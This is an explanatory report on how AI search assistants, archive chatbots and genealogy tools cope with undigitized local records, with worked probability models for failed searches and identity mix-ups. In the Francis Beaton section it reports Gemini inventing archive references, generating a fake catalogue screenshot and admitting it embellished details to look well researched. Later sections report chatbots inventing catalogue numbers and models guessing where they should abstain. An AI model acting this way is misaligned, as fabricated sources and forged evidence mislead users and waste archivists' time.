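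In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) examined which sources get through this process. They collected 1,901 news events dated April 29 to May 29, 2025, from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. The events came after the models' training data ended, so the models had to search. The researchers wrote a question about each event and sent it to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four models with web search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). They varied the language of the question and the user's apparent location, making 49,207 requests in total.

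When people asked in the local language from inside the country, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity). The difference between GPT-4o mini and Google alone was not statistically significant. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets made up more than half of the news sources in every system. Countries with more registered websites generally had a larger domestic share, so the models seem to have added to an existing imbalance.

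To measure diversity, the researchers calculated how much the answers to different questions relied on the same outlets:

C = average, over all pairs of answers, of (outlets in both) / (outlets in one × outlets in the other).

C is the chance, averaged over pairs of answers, that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches an outlet picked at random from the other. If one answer used outlets X and Y and the other used Y and Z, the chance for that pair is 1 in 4. The effective number of outlets is 1/C, so if C is 1 in 100, the system behaves as if it drew evenly on 100 outlets.

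The results on outlet diversity are more mixed than those on domestic news. When asked in English about events within a country, all four models drew on fewer outlets than the search engines did. In the local language, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity again drew on fewer, but Grok drew on more, and so did Claude for users inside the country. With the search engines, people in each country who searched in the local language got an average of 42 fewer effective outlets than people who searched in English from the United States.

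The models in the study were old or small when it appeared in November 2026, and current ones may choose sources differently. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers could see only the sources GPT-4o mini cited but everything the other models retrieved. They judged the sources rather than the answers, so a model that used fewer domestic outlets may still have answered correctly.

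The study's bigger limitation, when it comes to ordinary people, is how it defines "domestic". A national newspaper in Lima counts as domestic for an event in an Andean village, even if it never sent a reporter there. The researchers also left out events with fewer than five mentions in their news database. If models lean away from a country's own press even for events with at least five mentions, they may lean further away from village newspapers, but the study doesn't test that.

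### Does search improve answers about local subjects?

Search produced some of its clearest gains in an early experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Small models with retrieval did better on little-viewed subjects than much larger models without it. But Wikipedia already had a page on every subject in the test, so the experiment shows what search can do when a good page exists.

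*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) is a harder test, with 14,782 questions about 526 American counties drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit groups. An AI model wrote the questions based on news and Reddit, and people checked a sample. The researchers tested two models with and without web search.

| Model | Non-numerical questions, no search | Non-numerical questions, with search | Numerical questions, no search | Numerical questions, with search |
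|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Search helped Gemini only with non-numerical questions and GPT-4.1 only with numerical ones. The paper's abstract reports a 13.6-point gain for Gemini with search, but that figure matches a comparison with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with the same Gemini model without search, the gain was 4.3 points.

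GPT-4.1's loss of 11.4 points on non-numerical questions is surprising, because a model can ignore its search results. Part of the explanation is that it answered every question without search but left 7.1% unanswered with it. Even if all its earlier answers to those questions were correct, the remaining four points or so must come from questions that it answered correctly without search and wrongly with it. Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor pages and handle evidence that conflicts with what they learned in training. The scoring may also have contributed, since each accepted answer came from one article or discussion, and another page could reasonably give a different one.

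Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at searching. The sources are likely to remain hard to find, because search engines index county newsletters and small discussion groups unevenly. The questions also concern recent events and statistics. Results on a similar test using death notices from 1912 would depend much more on what libraries had scanned.

Search can bring in stereotypes as well as facts. Kerche and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lertvittayakumjorn and others in which Google search slightly improved Gemini's accuracy on questions about different cultures. Search also made Gemini more likely to choose stereotyped answers on a test designed to detect them. A model that can't find Ellen might base its description of her on a general article about Victorian laundresses, and the description would then have a real web page as its source.

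### Assistants built on archives

An archive can avoid some of these problems by building an assistant that searches only its own collection. The search would then rank Ellen's notice against other local records instead of the whole web. But such an assistant can search only part of what the archive holds or hopes to collect.

The European Parliament's archives website offers more than 2 million documents from 1952 to 1984 through a dashboard that includes Archibot. Archibot can take questions in any of the European Union's 24 official languages and find untranslated documents. The full archive holds more than 5 million items. An item may not be the same as a document, so the exact share available through the dashboard is uncertain, but a large part of the archive is evidently missing from it.

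Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports an 80% reduction in search and analysis time. The figure comes from the supplier and doesn't measure how often the answers are right. Delépine's article overstates the case by presenting retrieval as a way to avoid hallucination altogether, since a model can still misread or add to the passages it receives.

The evidence of errors is also thin. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained records of the Parliament's tests, which used thirty questions in French. According to ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), the model gave "Robert Schuman 7" as the name of a first president. ICCL's account doesn't make clear whether the question was about the European Commission or the Parliament. Schuman became the first president of the Parliament's assembly in 1958, so if the question was about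 the Parliament, only the "7" was wrong. Either way, a single answer can't establish an error rate. ICCL's stronger complaint is that the Parliament designed the tool for researchers, archivists and historians, then opened it to everyone without assessing how the general public would use it.

Luxembourg's national library launched its newspaper chatbot in 2023 as a free experiment. Users must log in with a library card or a Google account, according to the library's *Eluxemburgensia.lu now has a new chatbot* (2023). The chatbot searches eight million articles from digitized newspapers, and looks for articles in German and French whatever language the question is in. This could help an American whose ancestors left Luxembourg in the 1880s and who reads neither language.

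eLuxemburgensia's *F.A.Q* explains that the chatbot answers from a fixed number of articles and is "not as exhaustive as a classic search". For example, it couldn't list the opening dates of an annual funfair unless one article contained them all. The library recommends the ordinary keyword search for finding every reference to a person or place, which is the kind of complete list family historians usually want.

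The eight million articles do not cover all of Luxembourg's press either. In the presentation *chat.eluxemburgensia.lu*, Maurer (2023) said the library planned to finish digitizing its heritage collections in 2030. According to the National Library of Luxembourg, one release added 63 periodicals with more than 403,680 pages, including the *Luxemburger Zeitung*, which ran from 1868 to 1941. Before a newspaper like this goes online, a chatbot can write a fluent answer about the period without using that newspaper at all.

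The US National Archives has moved more slowly. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported in 2024 that the agency planned to launch a public chatbot called Archie that December, and that employees had concerns. The agency's inventory of AI projects lists a semantic search for its online catalogue, nicknamed ArchiAI, as a pilot in progress. The agency says the search is meant to find records without an exact match of terms. Scans of only about 3.7% of the agency's paper are online, but a catalogue can also describe unscanned boxes, so a better search could still point a descendant to the right one.

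### What the Roosevelt library built

*The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of such a system. Microsoft and the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library gathered about 300,000 records from more than forty collections. Anyone can ask questions about them through a free website called Campfire. A life-size digital Roosevelt also answers museum visitors' questions aloud, using a smaller set of material that curators have reviewed. Nearly 5,000 people talked to it in its first two weeks in July 2026.

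Most of the work of assembling the collection came before the AI. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026) credits the Theodore Roosevelt Center at Dickinson State University, where archivists, student interns and volunteers have been cataloguing records one at a time since 2007. *The Living Library* advises other institutions to start by listing what they hold and what they haven't digitized.

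Records enter the search index as soon as software has transcribed them, and curators correct them later. This is reasonable, because waiting for a person to check all 300,000 would have kept most of the collection out of the index for years. But it is hard to reconcile with the project's principle that every answer should be traceable to a verified source, because an unreviewed transcription is not verified.

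On a test sample that included handwriting, the project's standard transcription model had an average character error rate of 13%. Its output scored 0.944 out of 1 for similarity in overall meaning to the correct text, which Wang and colleagues regard as good enough for retrieval. That makes sense for a question about Roosevelt's views on forests, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for a farmer who once wrote to him. A wrong surname hardly changes the meaning of a letter, but it can hide the letter from a search for the farmer's name.

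The researchers acknowledge that a collection centred on one man's letters overrepresents his views and those of the people who wrote to him. They did not measure how often the answers are faithful to the sources, or whether historians find documents faster.

### A selection presented as the archive

*AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, an article for the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society*, argues that such tools can give people the wrong idea of what an archive is. Archivists and officials decided which papers to keep, other people decided which to digitize, and the assistant then picks a handful of the digitized ones. The user sees a few confidently worded paragraphs under a title such as "Ask the EP Archives" and could easily conclude that they draw on the whole archive.

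In the article's example from the European Parliament, Archibot reportedly drew each answer in 2024 from at most ten documents, chosen from 75,000 files that had passed a quality check. The archive then had about 1.5 million files available, so 95% of them could not contribute to any answer.

The article also objects to mixing two tasks. One is finding documents, and the authors think these assistants could be very useful for that. The other is explaining what happened, which requires a historian to compare sources, ask who wrote them and why, and consider what is missing. An assistant that goes directly from a question to an account skips most of this and may reduce a disputed subject to one neat story.

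The argument is convincing about how the tools work, but there is less evidence about how people understand them. That evidence is mainly the wording of websites and public comments, including one from a LinkedIn user delighted that history was now available without anyone filtering it. A few enthusiastic comments can't show what most users believe. Ordinary search boxes have also misled users of newspaper websites, who already tended to assume they were searching everything.

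Still, an assistant can make a gap harder to notice than a search box does. When a keyword search for Ellen finds nothing, the descendant sees an empty page and may wonder whether the newspaper is missing or the name is misspelled. An assistant may instead produce three paragraphs on working women in the town, with real references, which makes it much harder to suspect that a notice is missing.

The references are also the best argument for these tools. Luxembourg's chatbot follows each reply with a list of every article it used, so a reader can open the page and check whether the woman in the notice is the right Ellen Marsh. Readers can't check an answer from a model's stored knowledge this way. This advantage depends on people opening the sources, which Kerche and colleagues say they are less likely to do when a model has already written an answer.

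Semantic search also finds records that a keyword search would miss. A descendant might search for "laundress" when the newspaper printed "washerwoman", or know that Ellen died after a fire in Mill Street but not that she had remarried and changed her name. An assistant could find the report of the fire from the description alone. With the new surname from that report, the descendant could then run a keyword search for the newspaper's other mentions of her.

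## What happens when people use AI to trace their ancestors?

Family historians often search for ordinary people, so gaps in digitized records affect them directly. FamilySearch's *AI Developments in Genealogy* lists what family historians use AI for, including transcribing and translating old documents, matching records of the same person, suggesting relatives, and turning dates into stories. The evidence is best for transcription and search, where users can often compare the result with an image of the page, and weaker for suggested relatives. Chatbots are least reliable when they use stored knowledge to answer where a record is.

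### Reading and searching records

FamilySearch once relied entirely on volunteers to make its scans searchable. Now handwriting-recognition software picks out the names and dates first, and volunteers check them. A FamilySearch employee told Deseret News in *How FamilySearch is using the future to discover the past with AI* that the software might mistake a street name for a baby's name. FamilySearch grades the results and holds back records that fall below a quality threshold.

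FamilySearch's Full-Text Search, launched in March 2024, covers every word the software has read on a page, so it can find a witness to a will as well as the person who made it. Koch's *Roundup*, a review of genealogy tools, reports that it had processed 2.3 billion images by March 2026. Campaspe Genealogy's *FamilySearch* (2026) gives the site's own counts for January 16, 2026, as 2.4 billion results in transcribed collections and 5.9 billion images in untranscribed ones. If each result is one image, Full-Text Search covered about 29% of the total. Some of the untranscribed collections have name indexes, but readers can only browse the rest.

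New records are unevenly spread too. According to *New Free Historical Records* (sc woz, 2026), FamilySearch added just over a billion records from 31 countries in April 2026. About a billion of them were American, and 10 million were Irish.

Koch's magazine described the transcriptions as "highly accurate, if imperfect", based on impression rather than measurement. American Ancestors' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research* describes a record in which the software misread "Harvard College" as "Harman Collens". To allow for such errors, FamilySearch's *Full-Text Search* suggests replacing a doubtful letter with a question mark, so that "C?le" finds Cole, Cale and Cele. It also recommends putting names in quotation marks, which cut one search for Eliza Bowman in Lee County, Virginia, from 364 results to 10. But an exact search misses any page on which the software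 misread a letter of her name, so it makes sense to try both exact and inexact searches.

The strongest general models may now read handwriting much better than this. Gemini 3 had a character error rate of 0.56% on eighteenth-century manuscripts, compared with about 4% for earlier models, according to Genealogy's Star (2025), a blog by a former trial lawyer who now works on FamilySearch's shared tree. If errors are independent, a ten-letter name would be transcribed correctly 95% of the time, up from 66%. The figure is second-hand and applies to Google's model, not the software behind FamilySearch's search.

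People who can't read old handwriting can't easily check a transcription of it, which Genealogy's Star calls a catch-22. They can still look for the same name in other documents or see whether a second program reads it the same way.

Ancestry says it has more than 71 billion records and adds 10 million a day. It also says AI has cut the time it takes to index new material from almost nine months to under nine days. These company figures, reported in IDM's *Ancestry.com Bets $US450 Million on Record Digitisation*, measure size and speed but not accuracy. They also can't be compared directly with FamilySearch's image counts, because one image of a census page can contain dozens of records.

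Ancestry's version of full-text search is still in beta and open only to All Access subscribers. It covers selected collections such as wills, deeds and court papers. Ancestry's *Searching with Full Text Search* warns that transcripts may contain errors but gives no error rate.

MyHeritage released Scribe AI in March 2026. It transcribes and translates a document, explains why someone would have created it, and adds short notes on its reasoning. Koch's colleagues were impressed by its accuracy, though they didn't measure that either. For translation in general, FamilySearch promises only a "first glimpse" of a record's contents, which is often enough to decide whether to pay a translator.

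These tools can be very useful to experienced users. *Reflections on AI* (2026), from the blog Genealogy's Star, describes more than three years of testing whether a chatbot could do serious genealogy. The blogger now thinks Full-Text Search, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user chooses) can together support research based fully on sources.

### Suggesting relatives

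The AI Research Assistant on FamilySearch answers questions about a person in FamilySearch's family tree. It also selects up to five possible new relatives from the site's existing record hints and shows them on a user's home page. The *AI Research Assistant FAQ* says the assistant sometimes gives wrong answers based on an irrelevant source.

Experienced users have published several tests of the suggestions. *Comments on the FamilySearch AI Research Assistant* (2026), from the blog Genealogy's Star, describes a Danish census record that the assistant suggested in May 2026 for an Emma Gregersen, who was related to the blogger only through her supposed husband. A quick search returned tens of thousands of women with her name, and the blogger concluded that the assistant had simply matched names. Part of the argument was that the husband came from a town 359 kilometres from Copenhagen, where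 the couple supposedly married in 1936, but this is weak evidence because people often move to a capital city and marry there.

A second test, in June 2026, may have been too harsh. For William Inkerman Baxter, born in 1885, the assistant suggested a 1921 census entry for William "Rikerman" Baxter, born at about the same time in the same county. Genealogy's Star (2026) treats the two as different men. But "Rikerman" looks very much like a misreading of "Inkerman", the name of a Crimean War battle, so the suggestion could well be right. FamilySearch has only an index of that census, so a user can't check the original page there.

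In another case, the missing image hid a real mistake. *AI Research Assistant recommending partial name matches from index-only records* describes a user researching an ancestor called McGarrity who received several suggestions for people whose surnames merely began with "McG". The user knew which other websites had the images, and found that neither the names nor the places matched. Genea-Musings (2025) also judged that the first suggestion on its list was probably wrong, but found that the assistant worked fairly well overall.

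A handful of tests can't provide an error rate, and people are more likely to write about a bad suggestion than a good one. Economists have better figures for a similar task, linking historical records of the same person. In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, Bailey, Cole and colleagues report that human reviewers judged 15% to 37% of the links made by widely used programs to be false. But in *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019) found several methods with false-match rates below 5%. Those methods make fewer false matches partly by leaving more people unlinked, and a company that wants to offer its users new relatives every day has a reason to be less cautious.

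Small error rates add up on a family tree because each generation depends on the one before. If 5% of links are wrong and nobody checks them, a line going back six generations has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of being entirely right. With 15% wrong the chance is 38%, and with 37% wrong it is 6%.

### Writing a life

Ancestry's AI Stories, launched in December 2025, turns a record into a short summary and an audio narrative. The company says more than 500,000 people have used it. MyHeritage's AI Biographer writes a Wikipedia-style article about an ancestor, either from the family tree alone or with details added from records and the web.

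Much of what these tools add describes the period rather than the person. Koch tried AI Stories on the immigration record of a grandmother who came to the United States as a displaced person after the Second World War. According to the story, her record rested on years of "war, occupation, new borders, and the slow work of rebuilding", which is true of nearly everyone who came through the same programme. Koch also asked about another grandmother's neighbourhood in 1940s Cincinnati, and FamilySearch's assistant described it as "vibrant", with steep hills. The description seemed accurate but had no sources.

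A story can also get the record itself wrong. A blogger at Climbing My Family Tree (2026) found that AI Stories had misstated an ancestor's crossing from Canada into the United States, although the document recorded it clearly. Ancestry's technology chief told Semafor that AI inaccuracies are "never going to go away". To prevent one kind of mistake, the company has trained its model not to assume that a man fought in a war just because he had a draft card.

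### Gemini and the will of Francis Beaton

General chatbots can do more harm when they supply the historical record as well as the story based on it. In early 2026, Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* described how Lyn James, a family historian who uses AI on most of her research days, asked the free version of Google's Gemini about Richard Beaton of Over Compton in Dorset. His will was proved in 1590 in the Prerogative Court of Canterbury, a church court that dealt mainly with wealthy people and those who had property in more than one diocese.

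According to Gemini, the court's indexes also contained wills for Thomas Beaton, from 1639, and Francis Beaton, from 1652. James found Richard's and Thomas's wills in The National Archives' online catalogue, but not Francis's. She had good reason to keep looking because Richard's will mentioned a son called Francis, although Gemini had also produced the transcription she was using.

She asked Gemini to help her find Francis's will. It gave her four references, all in the series PROB 11/221, which contains real wills from the court. She looked up all four, and each was another man's will. PROB 11/221/421, for example, is the will of Lazarus Swett.

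James then asked how Gemini had found the record and requested an image of its search result. Gemini produced what looked like a screenshot of the archives' website, with a fifth wrong reference. The logo was incorrect and "Archives" had an extra "r".

When she questioned the image, Gemini replied that an AI tool had generated it and that Gemini itself had no live connection to the catalogue. It said it had guessed the references from the date and the series, and had added details such as "Quire 61" to make them sound better researched. This explanation is plausible, but it is also generated text, and James had no way to verify it. Gemini also said that the series contains no will for Francis Beaton. James's own search supports that, but Gemini had just said that it couldn't see the catalogue.

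The magazine repeated the experiment by asking Gemini for all the court's seventeenth-century records of Dorset men named Beaton. Gemini gave five references, but none was for a Beaton, and it missed the real will from 1639. The problem therefore wasn't limited to one conversation, though two are too few to show how often it happens. A model that searched the catalogue might have done much better.

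References like these are persuasive because their format is correct. The court, the series and the approximate date all fitted, and two of the three wills that Gemini first mentioned were real. A reader could discover that the third reference led to somebody else only by checking the catalogue.

### Twelve answers about the Hagenbuch family

A second test from 2026 was more encouraging. Andreas Hagenbuch emigrated from Württemberg to Pennsylvania in 1737, and his descendants run a website about the family. In *What Is All This Nonsense?* (2026), one of them asked Google's AI summaries, ChatGPT and Claude four questions.

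| Question | Correct answer | Google | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Andreas born? | March 15, 1715 | April 11, 1711; on a second try, 1715 | Correct | 1711 or 1715, probably 1715 |
| Who was the first Hagenbuch in America? | Jacob, in 1734 | Jacob, in "1:2:2]" | Correct | Correct |
| How many children did Andreas have? | 12 known | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| How was Andrew (born 1785) related to him? | Grandson | Correct | Great-grandson | Great-grandson, then corrected to grandson |

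A simple score leaves out useful details about some of the mistakes. Claude arrived at 11 children by reasoning that no original source shows Andreas had three wives, and then subtracting a child. The family historian agrees that the evidence for three wives is missing, but not that this reduces the number of children. Google's first answer about the birth gave the wrong year as its main answer and the right one only as an alternative. The top search result, just below, had the correct date.

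The historian also asked ChatGPT to sharpen a blurred photograph of Jacob Mosser's gravestone. The result looked like the same stone but included the name "Sarah Nichols", which isn't on the original. A descendant who saw only the new picture could easily add her to the family tree as Mosser's wife.

The test is very weak evidence of how accurate these systems are in general. ChatGPT got three of four questions right, but all four concerned one family, so they were not a random sample of questions about ancestors. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 19% to 99%.

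The family is also unusually well covered online. Claude cited the Hagenbuch website as its source for 1715, and ChatGPT described a church record of the birth and baptism, which the family's researchers also rely on. The systems were largely repeating research that the family had already put online. Nobody has built a website about Ellen Marsh, so a descendant who asked the same questions about her should expect worse answers.

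### The cost to archives

When a chatbot invents a record, someone may ask an archivist to find it. In summer 2025, a patron told staff at American Ancestors that ChatGPT had given a date for a Boston marriage in the late 1700s and three sensible places to look for the record. The staff searched two databases and then checked the exact pages ChatGPT had specified in the city's record books, but found no such marriage.

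Later that year the International Committee of the Red Cross published an *Important notice* about chatbots that invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano gives the International Humanitarian Digital Repository as an example of an invented platform in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. The Red Cross adds in the notice that a failed search doesn't mean it is hiding something. This matters because it holds records of prisoners of war, whose families may already suspect that officials know more than they have said.

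The notice exaggerates in stating that generative AI always produces an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Models can decline to answer, but they don't do so reliably.

Vergano reported in December 2025 that the Library of Virginia estimates chatbots write 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of those questions cite sources that don't exist, so the share of emails with invented references is lower. The 15% figure is one library's estimate, and other news reports that repeat it add no evidence.

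Invented archival documents take longer to rule out than invented books. A librarian can check a book against national catalogues in minutes. A letter exists in only one copy, which may be in a box nobody has listed in detail, so a failed catalogue search doesn't prove the letter was invented. The library plans to ask researchers to say when a reference came from AI, and to limit the time its staff spend checking. That is reasonable, but people with genuine references to badly catalogued records may get less help as a result.

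### What counts as proof

The Board for Certification of Genealogists, an American body, developed the Genealogical Proof Standard between 1997 and 2000 for deciding whether a claim about an ancestor is well enough supported. Family historians had previously borrowed a rule from the law courts, under which the side with more evidence wins. The board holds that more evidence does not always prove a relationship, since ten weak records can all point to the wrong man.

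The standard requires a genealogist to do reasonably exhaustive research, cite every source completely and accurately, analyse and compare the evidence, resolve any conflicts, and write a sound conclusion based on the strongest evidence.

AI can help with most of these, but the first is difficult. In its *Ten-Minute Methodology* series, the board says that genealogists should try to collect all information potentially relevant to their question. SKCGS's *Reasonably Exhaustive Research* (2020) quotes more detailed criteria, under which the research should use at least one original record and, where possible, any sources that indexes and databases identify as potentially relevant. But researchers can't use an index to find a register that nobody has indexed.

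Dutch Genealogy's *Benefits of Reasonably Exhaustive Research* illustrates how much may be missing from the indexes. Its author read through thousands of pages of court records to find the childhood home of Hendrickje Stoffels, Rembrandt's mistress, and prove who her parents were. In FamilySearch's *3 Ways to Ensure Your Research Meets the Genealogical Proof Standard*, a researcher found no vital records for Jesse Roberts of South Carolina because the state didn't keep them until the early 1900s. Knowing this, the researcher turned to the 1830 census.

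To claim reasonably exhaustive research, a genealogist has to know which records should exist for a place and period, and which of them the search covered. If a town has only two chapel registers, for example, a genealogist who checks both can claim to have covered its chapels. But if an AI assistant reports only that it found nothing in "available records", its user can't claim this, because the assistant hasn't said whether those records included the two registers.

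### Two women named Ellen Marsh

A careful person who doesn't know which records have been digitized can also settle on the wrong ancestor. Suppose Ellen Marsh, the laundress who died in 1912, never married, and her death notice gave her age as 58, which means she was born in 1853 or 1854. She was baptized in a Methodist chapel whose register is in the county record office, where nobody has scanned it. Her parents, like some others before 1875, never registered her birth.

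Another Ellen Marsh, a miller's daughter, was baptized in 1853 in a parish church ten miles away. A genealogy company has scanned and indexed the church's baptism register. When a descendant of the laundress's sister asks an AI assistant for Ellen's baptism record, the assistant finds one record with the right name, age and county, and suggests the miller's daughter.

The descendant opens the image, as the websites recommend. The record is genuine and the transcription is perfect. This check would have exposed Gemini's false references, but it can't show that the record was wrongly linked to the laundress.

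The chance that a single search result is the right person depends on how many others would fit and how much the search covers. Let *c* be the chance that any one baptism is searchable, and let *μ* be the average number of other women in the county with the same name and about the same age. If the number of such women follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of this kind, there are two ways to get exactly one result:

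- Ellen's record is searchable and no other is, with probability c × e^(−μc).
- Ellen's record is not searchable and exactly one other is, with probability (1 − c) × μc × e^(−μc).

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(right person) = 1 / (1 + μ(1 − c)).

| Share of baptisms searchable | μ = 0.2 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 59% | 42% |
| 60% | 93% | 71% | 56% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% | 83% |

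If the name is rare, a single result is probably right even when coverage is poor, but with one expected namesake and 30% coverage, the chance that it is right is only 59%. The formula also assumes that Ellen's baptism is as likely to be searchable as anyone else's. If 10% of baptisms are searchable for chapel families like hers and 30% for other families, the chance that the result is right falls to 27%.

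Many people shared a full name with someone else. In the historical data that *Application of Advanced Record Linkage Techniques for Complex Population Reconstruction* (2016) describes, the five most common first names and surnames appear in 30% to 40% of records. If a third of the people in a town of 5,000 had one of five first names, a third had one of five surnames, and first names and surnames were unrelated, each of the 25 combinations would belong to about 22 people on average, perhaps two of them in any five-year age band.

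Genea-Musings advises looking for other people of the same name in the same place and period. For Ellen, that means finding out what happened to the miller's daughter. If she was buried at two, or married and moved to Canada, she can't be the laundress. But the records that would rule her out may not be online either, and a descendant who sees only one candidate has little reason to look for them.

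### How the mistake spreads

Once the descendant adds the baptism to an online tree, the tree lists the miller as the laundress's father, and the site starts to suggest his parents and brothers. Suggestions from FamilySearch's assistant depend on the existing tree being right, which Genealogy's Star (2025) identifies as the assistant's main weakness. Even if a suggestion about the miller's mother is correct, accepting it adds another wrong ancestor to the laundress's tree.

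Cousins may then copy the line into their own trees. If ten trees name the miller, the next person to look may count ten sources, although they all repeat one guess. AI Biographer could turn the line into a well-written article about a miller's daughter whose social standing fell.

In a shared tree, at least, one person can correct the mistake for everyone at once. FamilySearch's tree had 1.8 billion people by early 2026, according to James Tanner (2026). But anyone can also undo a correction, and Genealogy's Star (2026) complains that users often change established entries without supporting evidence. *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025), by the same blogger, advises treating a chatbot's answer like an unsourced online tree unless the chatbot supplies sources. Ellen's chatbot may have been repeating such a tree, since chatbots can read public ones.

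At least one old genealogical error has reached AI answers. The wrong birth year for Andreas Hagenbuch, 1711, comes from a family history by Enoch Hagenbuch, who was born in 1814. In 2026 Google gave 1711 as its first answer, and Claude offered it as one of two possibilities, citing a "genealogy record". It is not known which copies carried the error from Enoch's account to the chatbots, or whether online family trees were among them.

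The wrong year in that example came to light because the family had found the baptism record and knew who had first given the incorrect date. A mistaken identity like Ellen's would be much harder to trace. The chapel register could reveal the mistake, but people have less reason to read it as more family trees name the miller.

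## How should an AI system say what its sources do not cover?

When a search for Ellen Marsh fails, an AI assistant typically tells her descendant that it found no record of her. That reply is of little use because it fits six situations that call for different next steps.

| Why the search found nothing | What could inform the system | What the descendant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The event never happened | A later record that contradicts it, such as a census entry listing Ellen as single | Look for that later record |
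| It happened, but nobody recorded it | The date registration began, or a list of newspapers in print that year | Try a different kind of record |
| The record is lost | A list of what once existed, compared with a catalogue of what survives | Look for copies and transcripts |
| Nobody has scanned it | The same catalogue, compared with a list of scanned volumes or issues | Ask the archive that holds it |
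| The system has no access to it | Closure periods, copyright dates and subscription terms | Wait, pay or apply |
| The search missed it | Error rates for the transcription, and the search engine's rules | Try other spellings or browse the pages |

A system could have a good deal of information about the last four before anyone asks a question, because they concern collections, and librarians can list what a collection contains. The first two concern the past itself. A press directory can show that Ellen's town had a newspaper in 1912, but not whether the editor printed a notice about her.

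A search can miss a record even when the transcription is accurate. *Fairness and Transparency throughout a Digital Humanities Workflow* (Beelen, Chambers and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for early reports of vaccination on seven newspaper websites. The earliest result on Trove was an 1803 article that contains no word beginning with "vaccin" and appeared only because volunteers had tagged it. On Chronicling America, searching for "vaccin*" should have matched more pages than "vaccine" but matched slightly fewer, because the site didn't support wildcards. An assistant that didn't know this could say it had searched more broadly than it had.

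### What a failed search shows

Suppose there is an even chance that the newspaper printed a notice of Ellen's death, and that the search never returns a false match. Of 1,000 women in her position, 500 had a notice. If the search covers 20% of the notices and 80% of those have the name right, it finds 80 and misses 420. It also finds nothing for the 500 women who never had a notice. So 420 of the 920 failed searches, or 46%, are for women who had a notice, and a failed search lowers the chance that Ellen had one only from 50% to 46%.

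In general, if *p* is the chance of a notice before the search, *c* the coverage and *t* the chance that the transcription has the name right, then

P(printed | nothing found) = p(1 − ct) / (1 − pct).

With *p* at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Coverage | 80% of names right | 95% of names right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 45% |
| 60% | 34% | 30% |
| 95% | 19% | 9% |

At 20% coverage, even perfect transcription would leave a 44% chance that the newspaper printed a notice. Repeating the search or asking a second assistant that uses the same collection wouldn't lower that chance.

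The starting chance matters too. English law required someone to register Ellen's death, so *p* for a register entry might be 99%. If a search with 95% coverage and 95% accuracy finds no entry, there is still a 91% chance that one exists, so the descendant should suspect a gap or error in the index before concluding that the death was never registered.

A list of scanned issues is also much more useful than an average for a whole collection. If Ellen died on Sunday, March 3, 1912, and the weekly came out on Fridays, a notice would most likely be in the March 8 issue. Suppose it could only be in that issue. If the issue is online with 95% of names transcribed correctly, a failed search lowers the chance that a notice was printed to 5%. If the issue is not online, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many other issues are online.

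The invented rates for Ellen's notice were 80% for survival, 20% for scanning, 80% for a correct name and 30% for open access. These rates can also show which explanation is most likely.

| What happened | Women out of 1,000 | Share of failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper printed no notice | 500 | 51% |
| No copy survives | 100 | 10% |
| A copy survives, but nobody has scanned it | 320 | 33% |
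| The scan is closed to the system | 56 | 6% |
| The text is open, but the name is wrong | 5 | 0.5% |
| The search finds the notice | 19 | – |

Among the women whose notice survives but wasn't found, 84% have a notice that nobody has scanned. An assistant could help their descendants most by naming the archive that keeps the newspaper. Suggesting other spellings would help very few of them.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

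A model that answers from stored knowledge has no list of scanned issues to check. It can abstain (decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge) or state how confident it is.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company updated in October 2026, measures how well current models do this without search. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for abstaining. The published scores imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

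| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong answers as a share of all those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but when it lacked the answer, it usually guessed. About 24% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Gemini's results look better for filling in a family tree, where one error leads to others.

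The lowest rate in the last column was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A model could get close to zero by refusing to answer nearly every question, so this rate needs to be read alongside the other measures. Argon was not among the top three for overall score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is a version of the same model as Fable 5.1 but has fewer safeguards, on the benchmark's public questions. The model abstained less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software, so the results may not apply to questions about laundresses.

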